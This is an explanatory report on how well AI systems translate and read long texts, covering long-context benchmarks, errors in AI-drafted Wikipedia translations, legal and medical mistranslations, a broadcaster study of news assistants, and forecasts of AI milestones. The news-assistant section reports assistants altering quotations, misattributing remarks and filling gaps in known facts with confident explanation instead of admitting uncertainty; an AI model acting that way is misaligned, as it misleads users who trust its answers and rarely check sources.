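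|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa, adjusted position signals | 56.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Other question-answering task | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |

The model lost more than half its accuracy on NoLiMa between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only about a tenth on the other task. The adjustment raised accuracy at every length without retraining on the answers, so the unadjusted model evidently had some ability it wasn't using. The adjusted model still lost almost half its accuracy as the text grew. These figures don't describe leading models, which handle far longer texts.

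Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models, including several leading ones, on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. In their retrieval task, the model reads a long conversation containing eight similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to a specified one. They average the scores over all lengths up to a limit, weighting each range of lengths in proportion to its width.

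For GPT-5.2, the average was 88.2 up to 128,000 tokens and 47.3 up to a million. The first range is 120,000 tokens wide and the second about 1,016,000, so the average x for the part beyond 128,000 follows from

47.3 = (120 × 88.2 + 896 × x) / 1,016,

which gives x ≈ 42. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 85.0 to 49.7, gives about 45. Both models reproduced the right reply less than half the time on very long conversations.

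GPT-5.2's average for question answering fell even further, from 74.9 to 30.5. But when the task was to label new items by learning from examples in the prompt, it averaged 98.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 98.3 over the whole range up to a million tokens. Extending the range to a million tokens lowered models' overall scores by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%. Some of the losses occurred because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window, which could remove the sentence the model needed to find.

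*LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 real documents and tasks of up to 256,000 tokens. It likewise found that the length of text a model can use well is typically shorter than its developer advertises.

### What explains the remaining errors

*ACC* (2026) describes scores on the ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test, its harder successor RULER and the original LongBench as largely saturated. Models also beat people who have 15 minutes to search a long document, and the best models can answer most plot questions about an entire novel they haven't seen discussed. They still make many errors when a question depends on weak hints or evidence from all over the text, or requires a correct explanation as well as a correct answer.

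One explanation is that models lose information as the text gets longer. The best test of this keeps the question the same and changes only the length of the text. Karpinska and colleagues ran this test on four collections of short stories, giving models either the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens, or only the story that the question was about. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 points worse with the whole collection, while the Gemini models changed little. All the models still made many mistakes with the single story, so length caused only some of the errors.

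Fiction.liveBench tests models on stories from a website for amateur writers. According to Epoch AI, it asks 36 questions about 30 stories and repeats them on versions of each story cut to different lengths. In results reported by The Decoder in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on stories of up to 8,000 tokens but did far worse at 192,000, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. o3's context window was 200,000 tokens, so a 192,000-token story left only 8,000 for its reasoning and answer, and the drop may have had little to do with forgetting. The scores are also coarse, because each of the 36 questions is worth almost three percentage points.

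Researchers disagree about why models do worse on longer texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which requires models to cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question, attributes the decline to difficulty finding the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that extra text lowers performance even when the model has found what it needs. Both may be right about different tasks, and the differences between models suggest that training can greatly reduce the loss.

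A second explanation is that models are bad at combining facts and keeping them up to date, whatever the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) kept the length fixed and changed the question. It gave leading models lists of random strings about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find either one run of consecutive strings that met certain conditions or every such run. Each list contained exactly one, so the correct answer was the same for both questions. Most models did much worse when asked for every run, because they then had to make sure that there were no others, though Claude Opus 4.6 did much better.

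Readers of novels face the same demand. To judge the claim that a mystery gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11, a reader has to consider everything before chapter 11. But a list of random strings has no plot, and Jain and Velingker limited most answers to 16,000 tokens, which may have left some models without enough room to check the list. The experiment also doesn't involve facts that change. A researcher could test how a model handles such changes directly by adding one sentence to a novel, such as one that moves a stolen letter, and checking whether the model's answers about later chapters change when they should.

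Third, models may fill gaps with what usually happens in similar books. In NoCha, the commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for fantasy and other invented worlds, where general knowledge helps least. Length doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. But the people who wrote the test claims may have found it easier to invent tricky ones about some kinds of book.

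Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the 50 excerpts of a book that best matched each claim, 17% of the text on average. It got 51.0% of the pairs right, compared with 58.2% on the same pairs when it had the full book. The rest of the book added only seven points, so GPT-4o was making little use of the wider story. SagaScale limits guessing by removing questions that models can answer without the book, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got almost 80% right. Newer models therefore get much more from the text itself, at least on questions about the main events.

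Searching a book repeatedly can make up for some of these weaknesses. Du and colleagues also tested models that saw only passages found by a search program. Claude Opus 4 answered 47.6% of the questions correctly when it got three passages from a single search, and 64.8% when it could search up to eight times and change its queries. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book, got 79.6% from the full text and only 60.6% by searching. The researchers didn't test reading and searching together, which people can do by going back to a novel they have read.

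## Errors in everyday and professional use

People who use a machine translation or an AI answer in daily life have no reference translation or answer key, so they learn of an error only if somebody checks the original or the error causes trouble. Studies of real use therefore reflect both how often systems make errors and how often people notice them.

### Wikipedia articles drafted by language models

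The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles for other language editions. A language model writes a draft, and the translator has to check every sentence before publishing it. In three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles this way. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post by OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, on the Wikimedia blog Diff, describes the results.

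In late 2025 OKA tracked what its translators changed between the machine draft and the published version of 119 articles in ten language pairs. They changed 27% of the machine's text. About 74% of the corrections fixed problems the model had introduced, and the other 26% fixed weaknesses already in the source article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original. Zimmermann concluded that nobody should publish such drafts unreviewed.

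The 5% to 6% is a share of the errors, not of the text. If all corrections were about equally long, meaning-changing errors affected between 1.0% of the text (0.27 × 0.74 × 0.05) and 1.6% (0.27 × 0.06, if every correction counts as an error). This estimate is rough because corrections vary in length: fixing a clumsy sentence may take twenty new words, and fixing a wrong date only one. It also leaves out errors that the translators missed. OKA had no comparison group of articles translated without a model, so there is no way to tell from it how many corrections an ordinary human draft would have needed.

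The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine per article. That may be more time than OKA's articles usually got. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* quotes a job advertisement in which OKA asked for 5 to 20 articles a week from people working up to 40 hours, which leaves two to eight hours for each. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota.

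Wikipedia editors found errors that had survived OKA's review. A draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book for the family's origin, but an editor named Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of the family. Other articles had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences. In the worst case Zimmermann describes, the translator had added material that wasn't in the source article and cited an unrelated page for it. He considers this a bad editorial decision rather than a mistranslation, but thinks the AI draft made it easier to overlook.

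Zimmermann says that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. Lebleu checked only the first few translations on a list and found errors. That sample is too small to give an error rate, but probably far more articles have errors than were flagged, because someone has to open the book to discover that a page reference is false.

The human check also had weaknesses. According to Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026), OKA didn't test applicants' language skills when hiring. Zimmermann acknowledges that some translators clearly hadn't read their own output.

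The editors decided not to ban OKA's translations. Instead, their policy since 22 February 2026 has been to block any OKA translator who adds more content that fails verification after receiving four warnings for it within six months. They may also delete everything a blocked translator has added, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. In March, English Wikipedia banned the use of AI to generate or rewrite articles, but Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) notes that the policy still allows some AI translation.

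Uncaught errors can spread to new translation tools. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2025) reviewed research on translation in journalism and reported evidence that developers are training new tools on poor machine translations from sites like Wikipedia, which makes the tools worse.

### Legal and medical documents

A wrong word in a contract or a prescription can do more damage than one in an encyclopedia. A 2026 BBC article gathered examples from specialist translators. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (in Swedish) and Taralej's *Ерата на AI* (in Bulgarian) summarise them.

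Ariella Baltié, a French-English legal translator, checked an AI translation for a client and found two serious errors near the beginning. The AI translated *le demandeur*, the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester". The phrase *Madame X, épouse Y* identifies Madame X as the wife of Y, but *épouse* can also mean "marries", which is how the AI translated it.

Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, saw a text in which the Greek letter μ, for "micro", had become "milli". A milligram is a thousand micrograms, so a patient given the translated dose would receive a thousand times the intended amount. According to Taralej, mistakes in machine-translated asylum applications have delayed the release of people in detention in the United States.

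These cases show how much harm an error can do, but not how often such errors occur. Translators remember the worst mistakes they have seen, and nobody counted the pages without any. Neither report names the systems involved, so some of the errors may come from old or weak ones. To measure the rate, specialists would have to check a random sample of complete documents, translated by people and by machines, and grade each error by the harm it could cause.

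*Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* collects 14 responses from Finnish police language services, the country's register of legal interpreters, lawyers, translators and others on whether AI makes human translators unnecessary. It concludes that human translators remain indispensable. The respondents know the work well, but their opinions can't replace a study that measures error rates. Several of them represent translators, and their responses concern rights, trust and data security.

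### Answers about the news

The largest field study of machine reading in everyday use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked 30 real audience questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", in one of 14 languages, and asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

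The assistants answered in late May and early June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added commentary and context. They marked each answer as having no, some or significant issues on each criterion.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
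| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Most of the difference between Gemini and the others comes from sourcing problems, including missing sources. The four were almost equal on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. If the rate is 20% and errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one seriously inaccurate answer.

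Only some of these failures are reading errors. In others, the assistant used old information or failed to reconcile it with newer facts. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Copilot also relied on a 2006 BBC article to tell a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

In other cases the assistants had the right text and misrepresented it. Gemini claimed that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, they were a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark that its source correctly attributed to a Ukrainian minister. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers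 with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them.

Problems were more common with some types of question than others. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories because they mixed articles from different dates.

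The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether a person with a search engine and the same few seconds would have done better. Asking for one broadcaster's reporting, which few people do, may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The judges worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers and were calling for tighter regulation, but bias can hardly account for errors anyone can check, such as naming the wrong pope or altering a quotation.

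There are signs of improvement since the BBC ran a similar test in December 2024. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance. The share with serious inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

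The EBU and its members hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page on the project. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer, separate test. The US broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot given this question corrected the error. Overall, chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time.

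NPR also put the questions to search engines, a kind of comparison the EBU study lacked. Chatbots exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than traditional search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test covers only propaganda, so its results can't be compared with the EBU's 45%. But it suggests that a chatbot can make many errors and still be better than what people used before.

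Few users would catch the errors themselves. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

### Why fluent errors are hard to spot

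When older translation systems misinterpreted a sentence, the output usually had odd word order or broken grammar, so reviewers knew where to look. Language models write smooth sentences whether or not they have interpreted the source correctly. Bereuter told the BBC that this makes errors much harder to find because the text now sounds entirely legitimate.

A translation system can make far fewer errors without much improving the published text, if the remaining errors are harder to notice. In an invented example, an old system makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 sentences, and 40 of them sound wrong. A reviewer who checks the original only when a sentence sounds odd will fix those 40 and leave 10. A new system makes only 10 serious errors, but just one of them sounds wrong, so the same reviewer fixes one and leaves 9. The new system makes a fifth as many serious errors, but the published text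 has only one fewer.

The reviewer could avoid this by comparing every sentence with the original, but that takes time and a good knowledge of both languages. OKA's translators now spend less time rewriting awkward drafts and more time checking facts and citations, which Zimmermann calls the slowest part of the work. Even people whose only task is to find errors miss many when they hurry, as WMT's judges did.

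### Why systems seldom report doubt

A human translator who is unsure of a phrase can ask the client or leave a note. Translation systems usually deliver one clean text in which doubtful passages look the same as the rest. The assistants in the EBU study behaved similarly, declining to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled a gap in the known facts with explanation instead of saying that nobody knew.

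A translation model's probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty about meaning, because each one applies to a single wording. Suppose a model gives the correct reading of a sentence a total probability of 70%, spread evenly over seven wordings, and gives a wrong reading 30% in one wording. The most likely translation is then the wrong one, at 30% against 10% for each correct version. A program that drew ten drafts and compared their meanings would find that about three disagreed with the others, which would be a useful warning. A program that shows only the most likely wording gives the reader no such warning.

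Training adds to the problem. The EBU report cites researchers at OpenAI who argue that tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess that is right with probability p earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so guessing pays only when p is above one half. Translation tests rarely give credit for admitting doubt. The Last Translation Benchmark, for example, counts a refusal as a failure.

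François Yvon, who studies machine translation at the French research organisation CNRS, told the BBC that the real breakthrough will come when systems can indicate when they are unsure. He also doubts that systems based on probabilities can become completely reliable, since the likeliest wording isn't always the right one. That is true, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate. A probabilistic system could choose wrongly only once in a million sentences, and no human translator is completely reliable either.

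### How small error rates add up

If each paragraph has a probability p of containing a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance that a document of n paragraphs contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a system that translates 99% of paragraphs without a serious error will make at least one serious error in about 63% of 100-paragraph documents (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

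| Paragraphs with a serious error | 10-paragraph document | 100 paragraphs | 1,000 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A 100-paragraph contract has a 95% chance of containing no serious error only if the rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 1,950 paragraphs. OKA's drafts were probably far from this before review. If errors changed the meaning of 1% of the text, in scattered phrases, they must have affected more than 1% of paragraphs, though not every change of meaning is serious.

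Errors in real documents cluster. A system that misunderstands a technical term, for example, may repeat the mistake throughout a text. If 1% of paragraphs had a serious error and these errors always came five to a document, 20% of 100-paragraph documents would be affected, compared with 63% if errors were independent. Errors are also more common in difficult subjects and poorly supported languages, so someone who translates only Yoruba medical leaflets should expect a higher error rate than the average.

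Review reduces the risk if the reviewer catches most errors. A reviewer who finds 90% of serious errors cuts a rate of 1% per paragraph to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one such error in 100 paragraphs falls from 63% to 10%. A second reviewer who also finds 90%, independently of the first, cuts that chance to 1%. But both reviewers may miss the same error if the sentence reads smoothly. OKA has begun using a second language model to compare each draft with its source. This probably helps less than an independent reader would, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. Zimmermann describes the second model as an addition to human checking, not a substitute for it.

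The acceptable error rate depends on what the text is for. Zimmermann told the BBC that unreviewed AI translation is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. In an encyclopedia, he said, an error can go unnoticed for years while journalists and other AI systems repeat it.

### Translators' work and pay

In a 2024 survey by the UK's Society of Authors, cited in CNN's *Like digging ‘your own professional grave’* (2026), more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had lowered their income. Realtid reports that in a survey by the Swedish union DIK, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments and 46% said it was pushing down pay. OKA's advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for full-time work.

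Employment figures are less clear. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford University found that between 2010 and 2023, translator jobs grew more slowly in US regions where people used Google Translate more. Jobs still grew, however, and most of that period came before today's language models. La Nación's *¿La IA reemplazará a los traductores?* reports that, according to official figures, employment in translation and interpreting in the European Union has continued to rise over the past ten years, though job quality seems to be suffering.

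Neither trend is strong evidence of how good the machines are. If a model halves the time a translator spends on each page and customers order twice as many pages, the number of translators stays the same. Jobs can also disappear while machine output is still worse than a professional's, because some buyers accept lower quality at a lower price. The romance publisher Harlequin France has begun trials with a company that uses supervised machine translation to cut costs, and has dropped some of its human translators. A court or a hospital might keep paying for a human translator even if the machine made fewer errors, because it wants someone who can be held responsible for the result.

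## Forecasts that used translation and reading as milestones

Forecasters often use translation and question answering as milestones toward human-level AI because anyone who knows the languages or the subject can check the results. Enough of the predicted dates have passed that we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, from 2016, in which 352 researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They also estimated when it would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a demanding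 version of human-level AI, since machines have to beat people at everything, including physical work.

Three of the 32 tasks concerned translation. The easiest was to match the work of an untrained bilingual, someone who speaks both languages fluently but has no skill as a translator. The system had to do this with most kinds of writing and in most of the popular languages, even difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The second was to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films, though the system could also use the usual training data for other languages. The third was to translate a text in a newly discovered language "as well as a team of human experts", using a single document written in both that language and English, like the Rosetta Stone.

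Three more tasks involved answering questions. In the first, a system had to answer "easily Googleable" factual questions, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, better than an expert with internet access. The second set the same standard for open-ended questions, such as when home insurance covers a new roof. The third required "good answers" to questions without a definite answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct.

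The surveys include milestones for translation and for finding answers. But none of the 32 original tasks, or the seven that Grace's team added in 2023, tests whether a system can understand an unfamiliar text, such as a SQuAD passage or a novel.

To get one date per task, Grace and her co-authors fitted a probability curve to each respondent's three estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2024 for ordinary translation (eight years after the survey), 2026 for learning from subtitled films, and about 2033 for the Rosetta Stone task.

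Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander compared the two rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged which milestones AI had reached by then.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Alexander's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 2027 | Not met |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | Not met |
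| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | 2036 | 2032 | Not met |
| Answer factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |

(His 2016 dates differ from the paper's by up to three years, probably because he used the respondents' median answers instead of the averaged curves.)

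Machine translation improved a great deal between the two surveys, yet the expected date for ordinary translation was four years later in the second. Alexander suspects that many respondents were guessing roughly, giving easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium-sounding ones five to ten and hard-sounding ones about 50, regardless of when Grace asked. This worked well in 2016 but failed badly in 2022, because ChatGPT came out three months after that survey and, by Alexander's account, met all three question-answering milestones at once. Respondents had expected them to take about four, five and ten years.

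Individual researchers also gave very different forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which nine researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance that "human-level translation" had been achieved. One said in a year and another in 200 years.

### Whether systems have met the milestones

Alexander's verdict on ordinary translation is out of date. In WMT's 2025 test, on texts mostly chosen to be hard, at least one machine beat the professional translator in nine of 15 language pairs. The survey's milestone requires only the level of an untrained bilingual in popular languages, so systems can meet it despite poor results in Maasai. They can also meet it despite rare mistakes, since an untrained bilingual would fall for some of the traps in the Last Translation Benchmark too. Systems have therefore met this milestone, probably by 2024, when the best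 ones already matched a professional in the careful English-Russian study. This is an inference from comparisons with professionals, because researchers seldom include untrained bilinguals in these tests. If it is right, the date forecast in 2016 was almost exact and the one forecast in 2022 was about three years too late.

The other two translation milestones are still unresolved. Today's systems mistranslate simple sentences in Hausa and Sandawe, but nobody first gave them a bilingual document or subtitled films to learn from. A fair test of the Rosetta Stone task would need a language absent from the training data and, for comparison, a team of experts working from the same document.

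Alexander was generous about the factual questions, because the survey's wording has the system find its answers on the internet and ChatGPT couldn't search the web in 2022. Assistants in 2025 could, but in the European broadcasters' study they sometimes had trouble even saying how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An expert with a browser would seldom get that wrong. Current models are stronger than the free assistants in that study and probably now do better than the expert on ordinary factual questions, though only a direct comparison could confirm this. The third question-answering milestone requires only "good answers", which systems clearly give.

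### How the dates compare with those for human-level AI

The survey has run twice more since 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, widened it to six publication venues in 2023. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives these dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows when the averaged forecast reaches 50%.

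| Round | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the researchers predicted that machines would manage ordinary translation 37 years before high-level machine intelligence arrived, so as a group they evidently didn't consider translation AI-complete. Someone who accepts their forecast therefore has no reason to expect human-level AI soon just because machines now translate well. Translation arrived when the researchers expected, which is mild evidence that their other forecasts were reasonable too, including 2061 for high-level machine intelligence.

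The 2023 survey results also suggest that respondents didn't derive their date for human-level AI from the milestones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts for the 32 tasks that appear in both moved an average of one year earlier, while the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 respondents expected all the translation and question-answering tasks within ten years. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys may have changed expectations for AI overall much more than for individual tasks.

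The dates for human-level AI are shaky. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the 2024 round's dates for these two milestones are 56 years apart. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. There may also be an opposite bias. According to Portfolio, only 10% of the researchers contacted for the 2024 round replied, and the organisers think people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

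### Kurzweil's date and the Metaculus questions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil said in a 2011 interview with the Huffington Post that machines would reach human levels of translation by 2029. He has long given the same year for a computer passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and he treats that as the arrival of human-level AI. Unlike the survey respondents, he expected translation and general intelligence to arrive together. Judging by the WMT results, the translation forecast came true about four years early, at least for average quality on common kinds of text. Human-level AI in the surveys' sense hasn't arrived, but 2029 is still three years away.

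Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, includes language tests among the conditions in its two most popular AI questions. Each question asks when someone will announce a "general AI", a single system that meets all the conditions. Alexander describes the easier question as requiring a system to take the SAT (a US college admissions exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The sentences are Winograd schemas, and the system has to score at least 90% on a robust version of that test. The harder question drops the schemas and requires expert-level answers in many subjects, success at programming interview problems and the assembly of a physical model kit. Both questions include a Turing test. Alexander points out that meeting even the harder list requires less than being able to do every human task.

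In 2019, systems reached 90% on the standard Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can interpret ambiguous sentences. But a Metaculus question with several conditions resolves only when a system meets the last of them, so passing the language condition early doesn't bring the date closer. Metaculus users evidently weren't treating ambiguous sentences as a proxy for everything else, or they wouldn't have needed the other conditions.

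Their record on AI is decent but not outstanding. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts scored 1.25 points better than a simple formula based on past frequencies over all questions and 0.88 points better on those about AI, though the AI questions may just have been harder.

### The time needed to correct a machine

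Most of these dates are guesses, but in 2022 the Rome-based translation company Translated offered a measurement. Its translators work in a program called Matecat, which shows a machine translation of each sentence and records how long the translator takes to check and correct it. The company divides that time by the number of words and calls the result Time to Edit.

Translated based its curve on 2 billion edits (MultiLingual, *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT*, 2022) by the 136,000 highest-performing freelancers on Matecat (MultiLingual, *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*). According to The Next Web (2023), editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds, along a surprisingly straight line. The company expected it to reach 1 second in around five years. A top translator takes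 about that long to check a word translated by another top translator, so from then on a client would do as well to start from a machine translation as from a top translator's.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is 0.21 seconds a year, and at that rate the last second takes 4.7 years, which leads to 2027. But a straight line can't be right for ever. This one reaches zero in about 2032, when translators would be correcting text without reading it. Suppose instead that the time falls by the same percentage every year. From 3.5 to 2 seconds in seven years is a fall of about 8% a year, and the time then reaches 1 second in

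7 × ln(2 / 1) / ln(3.5 / 2) ≈ 8.7 years,

or about 2031. Both curves pass through the same two endpoints. Translated's intermediate data favoured the straight line up to 2022, but the curve has to bend somewhere, and nothing in the data shows whether it will do so before or after the 1-second mark.

A second doubt is whether editing time measures quality. It falls when the machine makes fewer errors, but also when the errors become harder to see, the software gets quicker to use, or translators are pressed to work faster. Translated's target of one second per word is roughly the pace of WMT's judges in 2024, who missed most of the errors that slower professionals found. So translators could reach the target on smooth text partly by missing errors. To rule this out, the company would have to plant known errors in a sample of the suggestions and check whether translators still caught them as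 editing times fell.

The inference from editing time to general intelligence is even weaker. Translated's December 2022 announcement defined "singularity" as the point at which AI equals human intelligence. In the company's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, justified linking translation to this point by saying that language is "the most natural thing for humans". The article also calls translation one of the hardest problems for a machine to solve at a human level. But a machine may master one difficult task and fail at another. Even if the curve reaches 1 second on schedule, it will show only that professionals can correct the machine's drafts as quickly as a colleague's, on the kind of text that Translated's customers send.

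Translated has since narrowed its claim. *The Future of AI Translation* defines the "translation singularity" as the moment when AI consistently matches top human translation quality at scale, and the definition no longer includes general intelligence. The same page promotes Lara, the company's own translation model. The company already had a commercial interest in 2022, when its announcement predicted a tenfold increase in requests for professional translation and at least a hundredfold increase in demand for machine translation. That interest doesn't make the measurements false, but Translated sells both services and benefits from headlines saying that machines are nearly perfect and that demand is about to grow sharply.

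Translated also moved its date forward. *The translation singularity* (2026), a blog post by the competing service MachineTranslation.com, says that Translated aimed to match the top 1% of professional translators by 2025, and notes that the deadline has passed. WMT's 2025 results can't show whether anyone met that target, because beating the translator the organisers hired is a lower standard than matching the top 1%.

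### Gary Marcus's wagers

In 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, included reading in a forecast about human-level AI. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised if human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Musk never took the bet. Marcus listed five things that he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and said he would lose if it managed three of them. Two were to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motives, and to watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them. The other three were to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and to convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

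Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. It covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027, with a panel of judges. The bet reuses the earlier film and novel tasks with tighter wording. Both works must be new and mainstream, and the system may not consult reviews. Its answers about the novel must go beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even.

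Both deadlines are still ahead. The best published evidence on the novel task is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of almost 80% on SagaScale's questions about whole novels. Most people wouldn't consider a reader reliable if they got one in five plot questions wrong, so a judge ruling on that score alone would probably side with Marcus. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, the 2026 models are much stronger, and a year remains.

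The result of the wager will depend heavily on what "reliably" means, because the wager sets no pass mark. People who had recently read the novels in the NoCha test judged 97.4% of single claims correctly. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a person would answer 20 questions in a row without an error only 59% of the time. So the judges can't reasonably demand perfection, and a pass mark of 90% could give a different result from one of 97%.

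The overall result will also be weak evidence of how well AI reads. Marcus wins if AI fails any three tasks, and the list includes writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI understood every new novel and film perfectly. Marcus included comprehension because he thinks it needs abilities that language models lack, and the judges' decision on the novel task alone would test that view much better than the outcome of the bet.

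### Which groups expected too little

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they said were six months away typically took six to 18 months.

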